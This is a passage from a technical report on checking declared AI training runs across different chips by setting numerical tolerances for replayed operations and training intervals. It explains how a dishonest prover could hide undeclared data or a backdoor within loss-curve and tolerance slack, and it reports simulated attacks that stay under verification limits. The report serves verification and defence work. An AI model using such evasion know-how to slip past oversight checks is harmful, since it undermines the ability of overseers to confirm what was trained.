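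The verifier's smaller cluster has to split the work differently, which creates more room for mistakes. Liu and colleagues list typical errors that engineers make when they change the split, such as leaving out the step that adds up the gradients, failing to divide a gradient by the number of chips, or giving tokens the wrong positions in the text.

Some of these errors would barely show in a loss curve. For example, if a bug makes every gradient eight times too large from the first step, the division in Adam's update almost cancels the factor of eight.

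A short replay is much more sensitive to this bug, because it starts with the prover's correct averages. With Adam's default settings and a steady gradient, the first update would be about 65% too large. The verifier would see that immediately by comparing the weights.

### What a matching curve leaves open

A close match between the two training curves over a long run shows that the new program trains about as well as the original and rules out most serious faults in the translation. The two runs may still have followed different procedures, because quite different procedures can give nearly the same curve.

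The Ling Team compared FP8 and BF16 training of its largest model, Ling-1T, over 900 billion tokens. The losses differed by about 0.1% on average and by at most 0.25%. Changing the number format therefore affected the loss about as much as changing the chips did, although the two figures come from different models and the team may have averaged them differently. A verifier who accepted gaps of this size couldn't tell whether the prover had used the declared format. FP8 also raised the chips' utilization by about 15%, so a prover that declared BF16 but trained in FP8 would have spare computing time for something else.

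Training runs with different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, can also reach nearly the same loss. When the Ling Team searched for good values, it counted any combination within 0.25% of the lowest loss as near-optimal. Huawei's HiFloat4 and Nvidia's NVFP4 are number formats that store different values, but their losses were only about 0.1 percentage points apart.

A fixed target for the loss is even easier to meet. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved programs from Nvidia H100 GPUs to Ascend 910C chips. Twenty-seven of the programs came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss below 3.28 on validation text. The researchers kept the original training schedule and required each Ascend version to get below 3.28 at the same step as the original.

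An AI agent then rewrote the Ascend programs to make them faster, for example by fusing operations, and all the rewritten programs passed the same test. Two programs that round differently can therefore both pass. The 27 contest entries also used various training techniques, and all of them reached the target. Because the test sets only an upper limit, a prover that secretly trained on better data would pass too.

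The rewrites could also mislead a verifier who wants to account for the prover's chip-hours. For one contest entry, the agent cut the training time on eight Ascend chips from 563 seconds to an average of 283. An estimate based on the slower program would be about double the true figure, and a prover could use the spare chip-hours for hidden work.

Benchmark scores are no better at identifying a training run. MindVL-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B contain different language models, and the first was trained on 447 billion tokens and the second on more than 4 trillion. Yet in the results Huawei's team published, the two models score within 1.5 points of each other on five of six benchmarks and 1.7 points apart on the sixth. The team reported about the same margin between models trained on the same data with different frameworks.

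A dishonest prover could use this slack to hide training data. Suppose each batch has 4 million tokens with an average loss of 2. The prover replaces 0.1% of them with undeclared virology papers, on which the loss is 3. The average for the batch becomes

$$0.999 \times 2 + 0.001 \times 3 = 2.001$$

The change is one-thousandth, the same size as the limit on the mean difference in the Ling comparison. The prover would have trained on 400 million undeclared tokens over 100,000 steps. It could make the change even smaller by leaving those tokens out of its reported loss.

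Other changes might not affect the curve at all. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CertiSum* that without reproducible training, an audit may miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior set off by a particular input, such as a rare phrase. If that input never appears in the text used to measure the loss, the backdoor need not affect the curve.

A loss curve contains too little information to determine a model's weights. A run of 100,000 steps gives 100,000 losses, while the largest TeleChat3 model has about 1.1 trillion weights, which can change in many ways that leave those losses almost the same. The drift that Ma and colleagues saw on faulty machines was one such change.

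The engineers in these comparisons wanted their runs to match and could keep fixing mistakes until the runs did. None of them had to guard against a dishonest trainer. Developers also have little reason to publish failed ports, so the published cases may look better than the average port. In a treaty check, the loss log would come from the prover, which could edit it.

A verifier can still use the loss as a first test of its translation by loading the prover's checkpoint, running the declared batch and comparing the first loss with the declared one. If the two losses are far apart, comparing the weights is pointless until someone has found out why.

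### Comparing every bit

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps in the 4-bit format MXFP4 on both AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. They compared the training states, which is a much stricter test than comparing loss curves. They used a method that gives the same rounded sum whatever the order of addition, and the states matched in every bit. An undeclared document in one of the batches would almost certainly have broken the match, even if it barely changed the loss.

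The result shows that runs on two makers' chips don't have to drift apart, but the experiment was short and didn't include Ascend chips. The prover also has to use the method during training, because a verifier can't apply it afterwards to a run that used ordinary rounding.

Without such a method, how much two honest runs differ depends heavily on the number format. Before any training, Rhyner and colleagues also ran the same model on four GPUs instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16. A tolerance that suits a BF16 run could therefore be far too tight for a 4-bit one.

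## Setting tolerances for a single operation

A tolerance is easiest to set for a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. If both chips start from the same inputs, no differences carry over from earlier operations, and there is a mathematical limit to how far apart two correct answers can be.

### The worst case for a sum

When a chip adds two numbers and rounds to the nearest number it can store, the result is

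$$(a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

The unit roundoff, $u$, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for FP32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) for BF16. Adding three numbers from left to right gives

$$\hat{s} = \big((x_1 + x_2)(1+\delta_1) + x_3\big)(1+\delta_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ each pick up two factors, and $x_3$ picks up one. In a sum of $n$ terms, no term picks up more than $n-1$ factors, which the usual bound rounds up to $n$. If all the errors are as large as possible and point the same way, the factors multiply to

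$$(1+u)^n \le e^{nu} \le \frac{1}{1-nu} = 1 + \frac{nu}{1-nu}$$

as long as $nu$ is less than 1. Each term is therefore off by at most $nu/(1-nu)$ of its size, and the error of the whole sum is at most

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

The bound holds for any order of addition, because no term ever goes through more than $n-1$ additions. It covers two chips that add in different orders, provided both round to nearest. Each result can be off by the full bound, so results from two honest runs can differ by up to twice the bound.

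For 4,096 terms added in FP32, $nu$ is about 0.00024. Suppose the terms are all about 1 in size but have random signs. Their absolute values add up to about 4,096, so the bound allows an error of about 1. The sum itself would typically be around 64 because most of the terms cancel. An error of 1 would be about 1.6% of that sum, which is far larger than the error a chip would normally make.

With BF16 totals, $nu$ is 16 and the formula no longer applies. The error really can be large, since a BF16 total of 4,096 ones gets stuck at 256. Adding in pairs puts each number through only 12 additions, which reduces the worst error to about 5% of the sum of absolute values.

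### Probabilistic bounds

Rounding errors usually point in both directions and partly cancel, like the steps of someone who flips a coin to decide which way to walk. After 4,096 steps, the walker is typically about 64 steps from the start. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, credit Higham and Mary with the first rigorous version of this idea for rounding. It replaces $nu/(1-nu)$ with

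$$\exp\left(\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$$

and holds with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda^2(1-u)^2}{2}\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the confidence level. With $\lambda = 4$, the bound holds with probability at least 99.93%, and for 4,096 FP32 terms it falls from 0.00024 to 0.000015 times the sum of absolute values. For BF16 totals, it is still about 1.9 times that sum, which is too large to be useful.

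At a confidence of 99.93% per output, a multiplication with 4 million outputs could have about 2,700 results outside the bound. Covering all the outputs at once requires only a moderately wider bound. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) uses a formula that gives a $\lambda$ of about 8 for this case, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below one in a million.

These probabilities depend on the errors being independent and averaging zero. A weaker version of the theory requires only that each error average zero whatever the earlier errors were. But ordinary rounding isn't random, since the same inputs always give the same error. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls even the weaker model only a rule of thumb for deterministic rounding.

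Shi shows that the assumption of independent rounding errors can fail badly. In the example, a chip multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ and adds the results. BF16 can't store that factor exactly, and rounding it adds 2⁻⁹. All 4,096 terms have the same error, so the total is off by exactly 8. A tolerance based on independent errors would be only 1.42, so the check would reject a correctly working chip every time. Training has many such shared factors, because one weight multiplies values from many tokens.

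Truncation in matrix units causes a similar problem, because its errors don't average to zero. Bhola and Duraisamy show that biased errors can grow faster than the square root of $n$. Shi therefore returns to a worst-case allowance for these units. For 4,096 products on an A100, this is about 0.0006 of the sum of absolute values, or 40 times the probabilistic bound for rounding to nearest.

Even when the assumptions are reasonable, the bounds are often far too loose. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic*, multiplied random FP16 matrices on an H100, with 32,768 products in each sum. The largest relative error was about 0.01, while the probabilistic bound was about 10 and the worst-case bound about 100. The bounds were so large partly because some sums were close to zero, which inflates any bound on the relative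 error.

### Tolerances that engineers use

Engineers mostly use simple rules instead. A typical test accepts a result $o$ if it is close enough to a reference result $r$:

$$|o - r| \le a + b\,|r|$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $b$ a relative one. A fixed $a$ doesn't work for long sums. *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM* (2026) reports that with $a$ = 0.0001 and sums of 4,096 products, even a standard CPU library and Nvidia's cuBLAS disagree on one element. Its own rule therefore adds 0.0000002 to $a$ for each product.

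Liu and colleagues also raise the tolerance with the number of additions when they test TeleChat3's operations on Ascend chips. Their values are in the table below, next to $nu$ for the same number of additions:

| Additions | FP32 tolerance | $nu$ in FP32 | FP16 tolerance | $nu$ in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,000 | 0.0001 | below 0.00012 | 0.004 | below 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00012 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
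| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 200,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 98 |

The FP32 tolerances stay close to $nu$, but the FP16 ones grow much more slowly. Liu and colleagues say they chose the values from practical experience. They don't state whether the tolerances are absolute or relative, which matters a great deal for large results. They also give no tolerances for BF16. The jump from 0.004 to 0.07 at 2,000 additions looks too abrupt for a treaty, because a prover might be able to choose whether an operation falls above or below that threshold.

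The reference result comes from a CPU. Liu and colleagues convert FP16 and BF16 inputs to FP32 and do the whole calculation in that format. For FP32 inputs, they can use FP64, which has 29 more fraction bits than FP32. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written Ascend kernels, uses FP64 by default. It also allows a looser tolerance for some operations, recommends a cap of 10 times the default, and records the tolerance with the result so that readers can see which passes were relaxed.

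A precise reference matters because the verifier's own chip may be the less accurate one. For one gradient in Shi's tests, the kernel being tested returned 0.00146484 and an FP64 calculation gave 0.00146491. PyTorch's BF16 version, which such tests often use as the reference, gave 0.0018158, 24% too high. A verifier that compared an Ascend result only with its own Nvidia result could blame the prover for an error of this kind in the Nvidia result. It is safer to compare both with an FP64 result, which is practical for a single operation.

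Unusual inputs can make any fixed tolerance fail. Liu and colleagues describe an operation that multiplies a list of numbers together. Its backward pass divides by one of the inputs, so an input of 0.000001 turns a harmless error of 0.000000001 into 0.001. Their tests avoid this by excluding very small inputs. But a verifier has to check the inputs the training run used, and a dishonest prover might pick data that produces extreme ones.

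In simulations of one backward pass, Shi found that correct implementations needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs but 0.125 on rows of values very close to zero. Developers often loosen the test in response. One test for the vLLM inference engine had absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5 while the code contained a bug that corrupted its output.

Shi instead calculates a separate tolerance for each output number from the actual inputs. The software needs a description of where the program rounds and to which format, but the description doesn't have to specify the order of addition. The software raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two Nvidia GPUs. It also caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four sets of fixed tolerances. Checking took about 80 times as long as running the kernel, which is acceptable for a verifier that checks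 only a sample of operations.

### TAO's measured limits

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines theoretical bounds with measured differences to check whether a remote provider ran the model it promised. In this report's terms, the provider is the prover and anyone who reruns the model is a verifier.

TAO treats the model as a list of operations in a fixed order, between 1,000 and 5,000 of them in the models tested. For each operation it calculates a theoretical bound by following the error through every small step:

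$$\varepsilon_f = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \varepsilon_{x_i} + u\,|f|$$

The error bound for each step has two parts, the error passed on from its inputs and the new rounding error. For $e^z$, an error of 0.000001 in $z$ becomes a relative error of about 0.000001 in the result, plus a small allowance for the chip's approximation of the function. For long sums, TAO normally uses the probabilistic bound with $\lambda = 4$. It doesn't carry the bounds from one operation to the next, because they would soon become too large to be useful.

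To find tighter limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and on four kinds of Nvidia GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For each operation and each pair of GPUs, they recorded the 1st, 5th, 10th and further percentiles of the absolute and relative differences between the two outputs, up to the largest difference. They then took the highest value they saw at each percentile and multiplied it by 3.

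An operation passes only if its differences stay below the limit at every percentile, which is much stricter than limiting only the largest difference. Suppose the limit is 0.000003 for the median difference and 0.00003 for the largest. A prover that shifts every number by 0.00001 stays below the limit for the largest difference but fails at the median.

For the two language models with published error distributions, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For Qwen3-8B, most differences were between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while most bounds were between 0.001 and 0.01. The gap was much smaller for the image classifier ResNet-152.

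Fifty inputs is a small sample. Yao and colleagues show that their estimates had stabilized by then, but they give figures only for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. False rejections are more likely to come from the largest differences, which are harder to estimate.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, together with the limits. The prover then runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the input, the output and details such as the chip and number formats. If nobody objects before a deadline, the result stands.

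A verifier that gets a result outside the limits can open a dispute. The prover splits the list of operations into parts and publishes hashes of the values that enter and leave each part. The verifier recomputes the parts in order and names the first one whose output is outside the limits. This means it accepts all the earlier parts, so the two sides agree on the inputs to the disputed part. They repeat this process on the disputed part until only one operation is left.

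Suppose a model has 4,096 operations and the prover tampered with number 2,700. The first half matches, so the dispute narrows to operations 2,049 to 4,096, and the next split narrows it to 2,049 to 3,072. After twelve rounds in total, only operation 2,700 is left.

In the experiments, splitting in two took 11 to 13 rounds, and the verifier did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation in total as running the model once. Splitting into 12 or more parts cut the rounds to about 3. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 parts, because with more parts the time saved levels off and each round has more hashes to handle.

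Both sides now have the same inputs for one operation, and there are two ways to judge it:

- If any output number lies outside the theoretical bound around a reference result, the prover loses. This check is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.
- If all the numbers are within the bound but the differences exceed the measured limits, a small committee reruns the operation and votes. This check is much stricter, but it works only if most of the committee is honest.

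The system adds about 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B because it requires deterministic settings. The prover needs these settings because it publishes only the input and output at first. In a dispute, it has to recompute the values in between and reach the same output.

TAO deters cheating with financial deposits. If verifiers check 5% of results, the penalty has to be at least 20 times what the prover saves by cheating. A state hiding a forbidden training run would probably have much more at stake than the cost of the computation.

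### Attacks and false alarms

Yao and colleagues also tested their system against a simulated attacker that knew the model, the input and all the limits. The attacker added small errors to the output of many operations at once, trying to change the model's answer while staying within the limit at each operation. To find the most effective errors, it repeatedly calculated how each change would affect the gap between the original answer and the target answer, adjusted the errors, and reduced any that exceeded the limit. It tried five target answers per input, some nearly as likely as the original and some very unlikely.

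The table shows how often the attack succeeded under each kind of limit. A range covers the groups of easier and harder targets:

| Model | Measured limits | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

With the measured limits, the attacks never succeeded and closed at most about 4% of the gap on average. With limits three times looser, they still never succeeded, but they closed up to about 12% on average. The worst-case bounds are mathematically sound and never reject an honest result, but they did badly because an attacker can use all the deviation they allow.

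Tests on 1,000 honest inputs produced no false alarms. That is a good result for an inference service, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a verifier that replayed 1,000 training steps would almost certainly accuse an honest prover at least once.

The attack tests also involved changing one answer, which requires a large effect in a single pass. A prover that cheats in training could instead make tiny changes at every step, and the tests don't measure how far those could add up.

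### From FP32 inference to BF16 training

TAO's experiments covered only FP32 inference, and its theoretical bounds assume IEEE rounding to nearest. The researchers also switched off TF32. Nvidia's matrix units can process FP32 data in this shortened format, but without it Nvidia GPUs normally multiply FP32 matrices in their ordinary arithmetic units. So the experiments mostly avoided the truncating matrix units that Khattak and Mikaitis studied and that real training runs rely on.

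Differences in practice can be much larger than those TAO measured. Cankaya found differences of 1% to 5% between two CUDA versions, and these grew from layer to layer, while Yao and colleagues saw no steady growth with depth. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is too large to justify reusing TAO's limits for ordinary BF16 software.

BF16 probably needs a different kind of limit as well as different numbers. Most honest BF16 results would match exactly, and the rest would differ by a full step of 0.4% to 0.8%. If fewer than 1% of the values differ, even the 99th percentile difference is zero, and so is a limit set at three times that. An honest run would fail if slightly more than 1% of its values changed, but a dishonest prover could move just under 1% of the values by up to three steps each.

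Shi's method handles rounding on storage better than a fixed tolerance does because it works out which stored values are possible. In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078125, and the rounding boundary between them is about 1.0039. With an allowed error of 0.0001, only 1 is acceptable if the reference value before storage is 1.0020, but either value is acceptable if the reference is 1.0039. In one library of training kernels, Shi's software caught all 11 planted faults that truncated results on storage, while the best fixed tolerance caught 3.

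TAO's theoretical bounds are for forward operations, so a backward pass needs new ones. Its sums can also be much longer, because the gradient of one weight may combine contributions from every token in the batch. For a sum of 4 million terms in FP32, the worst-case error bound is 31% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, and the probabilistic bound is about 0.05%. Kernels with atomic additions would also have to run many times during calibration, because their results vary between runs even on one chip. Shi's work is again more directly relevant, because it includes tests of backward kernels in BF16, though only on Nvidia GPUs.

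Yao and colleagues only sketch how TAO would work for training. The two sides would find the earliest disputed step, then the disputed operation within it. (OVIG, by Su and colleagues, checks whole intervals of training instead.) For near-ties, such as two experts with almost equal scores, Yao and colleagues suggest a rule fixed in advance. That helps, but a pair of scores could still be close enough for the rule to apply on one chip and not on the other.

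Ascend needs its own measurements of both matrix multiplication and functions such as exponentials. Yao and colleagues expect their method to work on other accelerators if each is calibrated separately. The theoretical bounds are harder to apply to Ascend because we don't know how its cube unit rounds. Xue and colleagues derive a bound for their way of building FP32 multiplication from FP16 parts on Ascend. For sums of more than a few dozen products, the largest term in that bound comes from FP32 addition, which they assume rounds to nearest.

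Random tests may not be enough to fill this gap. Shi's calibration takes less than a minute per GPU and correctly detected that the A100 truncates in blocks of 8. But an early version of the allowance for truncation failed on a sum with one large product and many tiny ones. The chip dropped the tiny products, and the error reached 1.97 times the allowance. An allowance for Ascend based only on typical data could fail in the same way.

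Calibration across makers also requires honest runs on Ascend chips. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) set its tolerances at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of earlier errors. These tolerances flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and only 1.1% of correct ones. When Shi applied the same rule to other kernels, it rejected 31% to 41% of correct runs. The verifier should therefore calibrate on the declared model, with data and checkpoints from the run being checked. It should also operate or supervise the Ascend chips during calibration, because a prover that ran them alone could choose unusually noisy kernels to widen the tolerance.

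## Setting tolerances for an interval of training

Replaying an interval of training combines the rounding differences from every operation in every step, and each step passes its differences on to the next. Theoretical bounds on these differences are already loose for one operation and would be useless over a whole interval. Researchers instead repeat honest training, measure how far apart the results are, and set the tolerance somewhat above that. Their methods differ mainly in whether they compare weights or gradients at the end of the interval.

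### Distance between weights

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues have the verifier load a checkpoint $W_t$, repeat the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accept the declared weights $W_{t+k}$ if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier has to calibrate $\delta$ in advance, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the training settings and the length of the interval. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could instead prescribe an acceptable range.

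The reference distance is the distance between two models of the same design trained from different starting weights, with the data in a different order. The tolerance has to be above the largest error an honest replay produces and below this reference distance. For a 20-layer image classifier, the error from an honest replay was 0.001 of the reference distance after one step. After a replay of the whole run, 78,000 steps, it was 0.955, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as a separately trained one. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered that figure only to 0.569. Replaying about 390 steps at a time without those settings kept the error below 0.569.

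For one-step intervals, these figures allow any tolerance between 0.001 and 1, though a value near the top would rule out only unrelated models. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few training updates, but in a one-step interval that is as large as the change the verifier is trying to check. Srivastava and colleagues note that later researchers have shown that provers can forge records that pass such tests.

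Jia and colleagues also halved the storage by saving the weights in FP16, which is too imprecise for a tight tolerance. Rounding to FP16 can change a weight by almost 0.05%. In the made-up example of error growth, the chips added a difference of 0.0001% per step, so rounding the saved weights would add much more error than the chips. A verifier that replays short intervals should require FP32 checkpoints.

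### Dividing by the distance travelled

The reference distance is fixed for the whole run, but training usually moves the weights less toward the end, as the learning rate falls. If a late interval moves them by 0.1% of the reference distance, a tolerance of 1% of that distance would be ten times as large as the movement itself.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem in SciCheck by comparing the error with the movement in the same interval:

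$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

The interval starts at weights $w$, the prover declares that it ended at $w'$, and the verifier's replay ends at $\hat{w}$.

Suppose a model has two weights that start at (1, 2). The replay ends at (1.03, 2.04), a distance of 0.05 from the start. The prover declared (1.03003, 2.03996), which is 0.00005 from the replay's endpoint, so the normalized error is 0.00005 / 0.05 = 0.001. If the prover had declared (1.033, 2.044) instead, the normalized error would be 0.1.

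To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model of its own under the same specification, replays intervals of that run, and multiplies the largest error by 10. The tolerance can't go below 0.0001. If the largest honest error is 0.0005, the tolerance is 0.005, and the verifier accepts the first declaration above but rejects the second. If the largest honest error is 0.02, the tolerance is 0.2, and the verifier accepts both.

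Nguyen and colleagues replayed intervals of 50 steps on three kinds of small model. On the image classifier, whose operations weren't bit-reproducible, the tolerance varied from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on which run the verifier calibrated on. At 0.84, a declared endpoint can be wrong by 84% of the distance the weights moved and still pass. Yet the replay test rejected about 3% of honest image-classifier runs. A margin of 10 was too loose for some calibrations and too tight for others, which suggests that one reference run isn't enough to calibrate on.

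The verifier rejected every run with tampered gradients or corrupted labels, but not every run in which the prover had fabricated 10% of the training. Nguyen and colleagues examined 22 of these runs that passed. In 21 of them, the random sample of intervals had missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier replayed a partly fabricated interval but measured an error of 0.58, which was within the tolerance of 0.65.

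SciCheck also screens runs using summary statistics of the gradients, such as their size and spread. The prover supplies these statistics, though, and none of the statistical detectors could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues used models with at most about 500,000 parameters, and the only accelerator they name is an Nvidia H100. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's own reference run. That would be too expensive for a large language model, so a verifier would have to calibrate on a few intervals instead.

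### OVIG's comparison of gradients

OVIG, a method designed by Su and colleagues, compares gradients instead of weights. It is meant for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the code settings and the random seeds. The company trains the model and commits to a chain of checkpoints, in which the end of each interval is also the start of the next. A committee then checks a random sample of intervals.

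For each sampled interval, a committee member:

1. loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the declared steps on its own chip, whatever kind that is
2. computes the gradient at the weights it has reached
3. computes the gradient at the weights the company declared, on the same chip and the same batch
4. subtracts one gradient from the other, value by value, and ignores the signs

The last two calculations both compute gradients on the verifier's chip, so those gradients differ mainly because the weights differ.

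Under the approximation used in the error-growth formula, a weight difference of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 5, but by only 0.0001 where the curvature is 0.1. Su and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test gives more weight to differences that affect the training objective. They also point out that operations such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, can shrink the traces that cheating leaves in the weights.

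A gradient test can miss large differences in the weights if the loss is flat in some direction on the batch used for the check, because differences in that direction barely change the gradient. Su and colleagues accept this limitation and promise only to detect deviations that are visible in the gradient. But the verifier already has both sets of weights, so it could also apply a weight test with almost no extra computation.

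### Percentiles instead of one number

A distance reduces millions of differences to one number, so it can't show how they are distributed. The differences (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both give a distance of 2, but their medians are 1 and 0, and their maximums are 1 and 2. Su and colleagues therefore set limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, for both absolute and relative differences. An interval has to stay within all 46 limits.

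They calibrate the limits on a short honest run (100 steps in most tests), which they replay on several kinds of GPU. For each value in the gradient, they record the largest difference on any GPU in any interval. They take the percentiles of these maximums and multiply them by 3, the same safety factor that Yao and colleagues used for single operations in TAO.

Taking the maximums first makes the limits looser than they appear. Suppose honest differences follow a bell curve, and 100 intervals on ten GPUs give 1,000 independent readings for each value. The largest would typically be about five times the median reading. After the multiplication by 3, the limit at the median would be about 15 times the difference an ordinary honest replay produces.

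Calibrating early in training makes the limits looser, because gradients from honest runs differ most then. Su and colleagues found that adding more calibration steps changed the limits by at most 7.3% at the percentiles they examined, and they describe the limits as stable. Some of that stability comes from how the limits are defined. They record the largest difference so far, so later steps with smaller differences can't lower them. With longer intervals, a single one can strongly affect the limits. When Su and colleagues left out one of ten 200-step intervals, the relative limit at the median changed by as much as 83%. A treaty verifier would do better to calibrate separately for the early, middle and late parts of a run.

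Sampling makes the method practical for large models. Su and colleagues checked 200,000 randomly chosen values out of 24.9 million, which cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.035 seconds. With 99% confidence, each sampled percentile was within about half a percentage point of its true rank. That accuracy depends almost entirely on sample size, so 200,000 values would work just as well for a model with 285 billion weights. But the sample would almost certainly miss a change confined to a thousand of those weights.

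### How often honest runs fail

Su and colleagues calibrated on ten GPUs, nine of them from Nvidia:

| Maker | Type | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data center | A100, L4 |
| Nvidia | Workstation | RTX A4500, RTX 4000 Ada, RTX PRO 4000, RTX PRO 4500, RTX PRO 6000 |
| Nvidia | Gaming | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 |
| AMD | Data center | MI300X |

The experiments fine-tuned parts of four models: the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Limits set from the first 100 steps, with no safety factor, were tested on the next 3,000 honest steps. The absolute limits rejected at most 0.2% of those steps, and the relative limits rejected at most 0.433%.

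Su and colleagues then restored the factor of 3 and tested whether limits from one setup work in another. Changing which layers they trained, or the maximum length of the texts, produced at most 1 false rejection in 1,000 intervals. Changing the verifier's GPU produced none. Changing the data mattered more. Limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals of training on general instructions, though the reverse produced no false rejections. All the GPUs in the hardware test came from Nvidia, and they don't report results for the AMD chip separately.

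A false-alarm rate below 1% per interval can still cause trouble when the verifier checks many intervals. If 4 of an honest run's 1,000 intervals would fail and the verifier checks 50 at random, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A single failure therefore isn't enough to accuse a state of cheating, but the verifier should examine that interval more closely.

### What OVIG detected

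The first group of adversarial tests covered four kinds of shortcut or tampering: skipped data, outdated updates, undeclared lower precision and altered inputs. OVIG detected every case and made no false rejections at interval lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. With one-step intervals, the differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

In the second, harder group, a simulated attacker knew the limits and tried to change selected predictions while staying within them. It never succeeded under OVIG's limits, though without any limits it succeeded on 86% of its targets for Qwen3-4B and on all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large. Benchmarks did not help detect successful attacks. In a separate test without limits, all ten targeted changes to ResNet-152 worked, but its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

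Su and colleagues also gave the attacker a weight-distance test to pass. This table shows how often it succeeded:

| Steps per interval | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | BERT-large, weight distance | ResNet-152, weight distance | All three, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

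The weight test gets worse over longer intervals because the honest distance grows and the tolerance has to grow with it. It did badly even though its limit was the largest honest distance, not three times that distance. This is good evidence for comparing gradients, although it comes from OVIG's designers, who didn't reproduce the full earlier protocol.

Long intervals also reduce the computation OVIG needs. Su and colleagues estimated the computation for fine-tuning over a million steps with five verifiers, each checking 5% of the intervals. With 2,000-step intervals, verification added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration. With one-step intervals, the total was more than 16 times the computation for training alone. Besides saving storage, the longer intervals cut the evidence sent to each verifier by a similar factor of about 2,000, from 8.83 tebibytes to 4.53 gibibytes.

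Pretraining would be a much harder test. In the main Qwen experiments, Su and colleagues trained a single matrix in the last layer and froze the rest of the model, so the backward pass was very short and most of the weights couldn't drift. In one further test they trained about a billion parameters, and the differences between honest runs still stayed within the limits.

The limits also depend on the number format. In the precision test, the company had declared FP32, and the limits were so tight that a secret switch to FP16 exceeded them by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 22,000. Large developers mostly train in BF16, whose steps are eight times coarser than FP16's, so honest runs on different chips would probably need much looser limits, which would give a dishonest prover more room to cheat undetected.

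The cost and hardware tests used plain gradient descent rather than an optimizer like Adam, which keeps running averages that a prover could tamper with. Su and colleagues have the verifier check that such stored values are consistent, but they treat attacks on them as out of scope.

### What a tolerance can't detect

A prover can make a change undetected if it produces a smaller difference than the tolerance, because the verifier sees only the total difference and can't separate the effect of cheating from differences caused by the chips. For example, a few undeclared documents in one large batch might change the gradient by less than switching chips does. Better calibration reduces the size of the changes that can go undetected, but it can't rule them out while the two chips round differently.

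No tolerance can catch dishonesty that is built into the declaration itself. If the declared data contains poisoned documents, or the declared code plants a backdoor, an honest replay will reproduce the result and the check will pass. This matters less in OVIG's original setting, where the customer writes the specification. In a treaty, the prover writes it, so somebody also has to inspect the data and the code.

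### How small deviations add up

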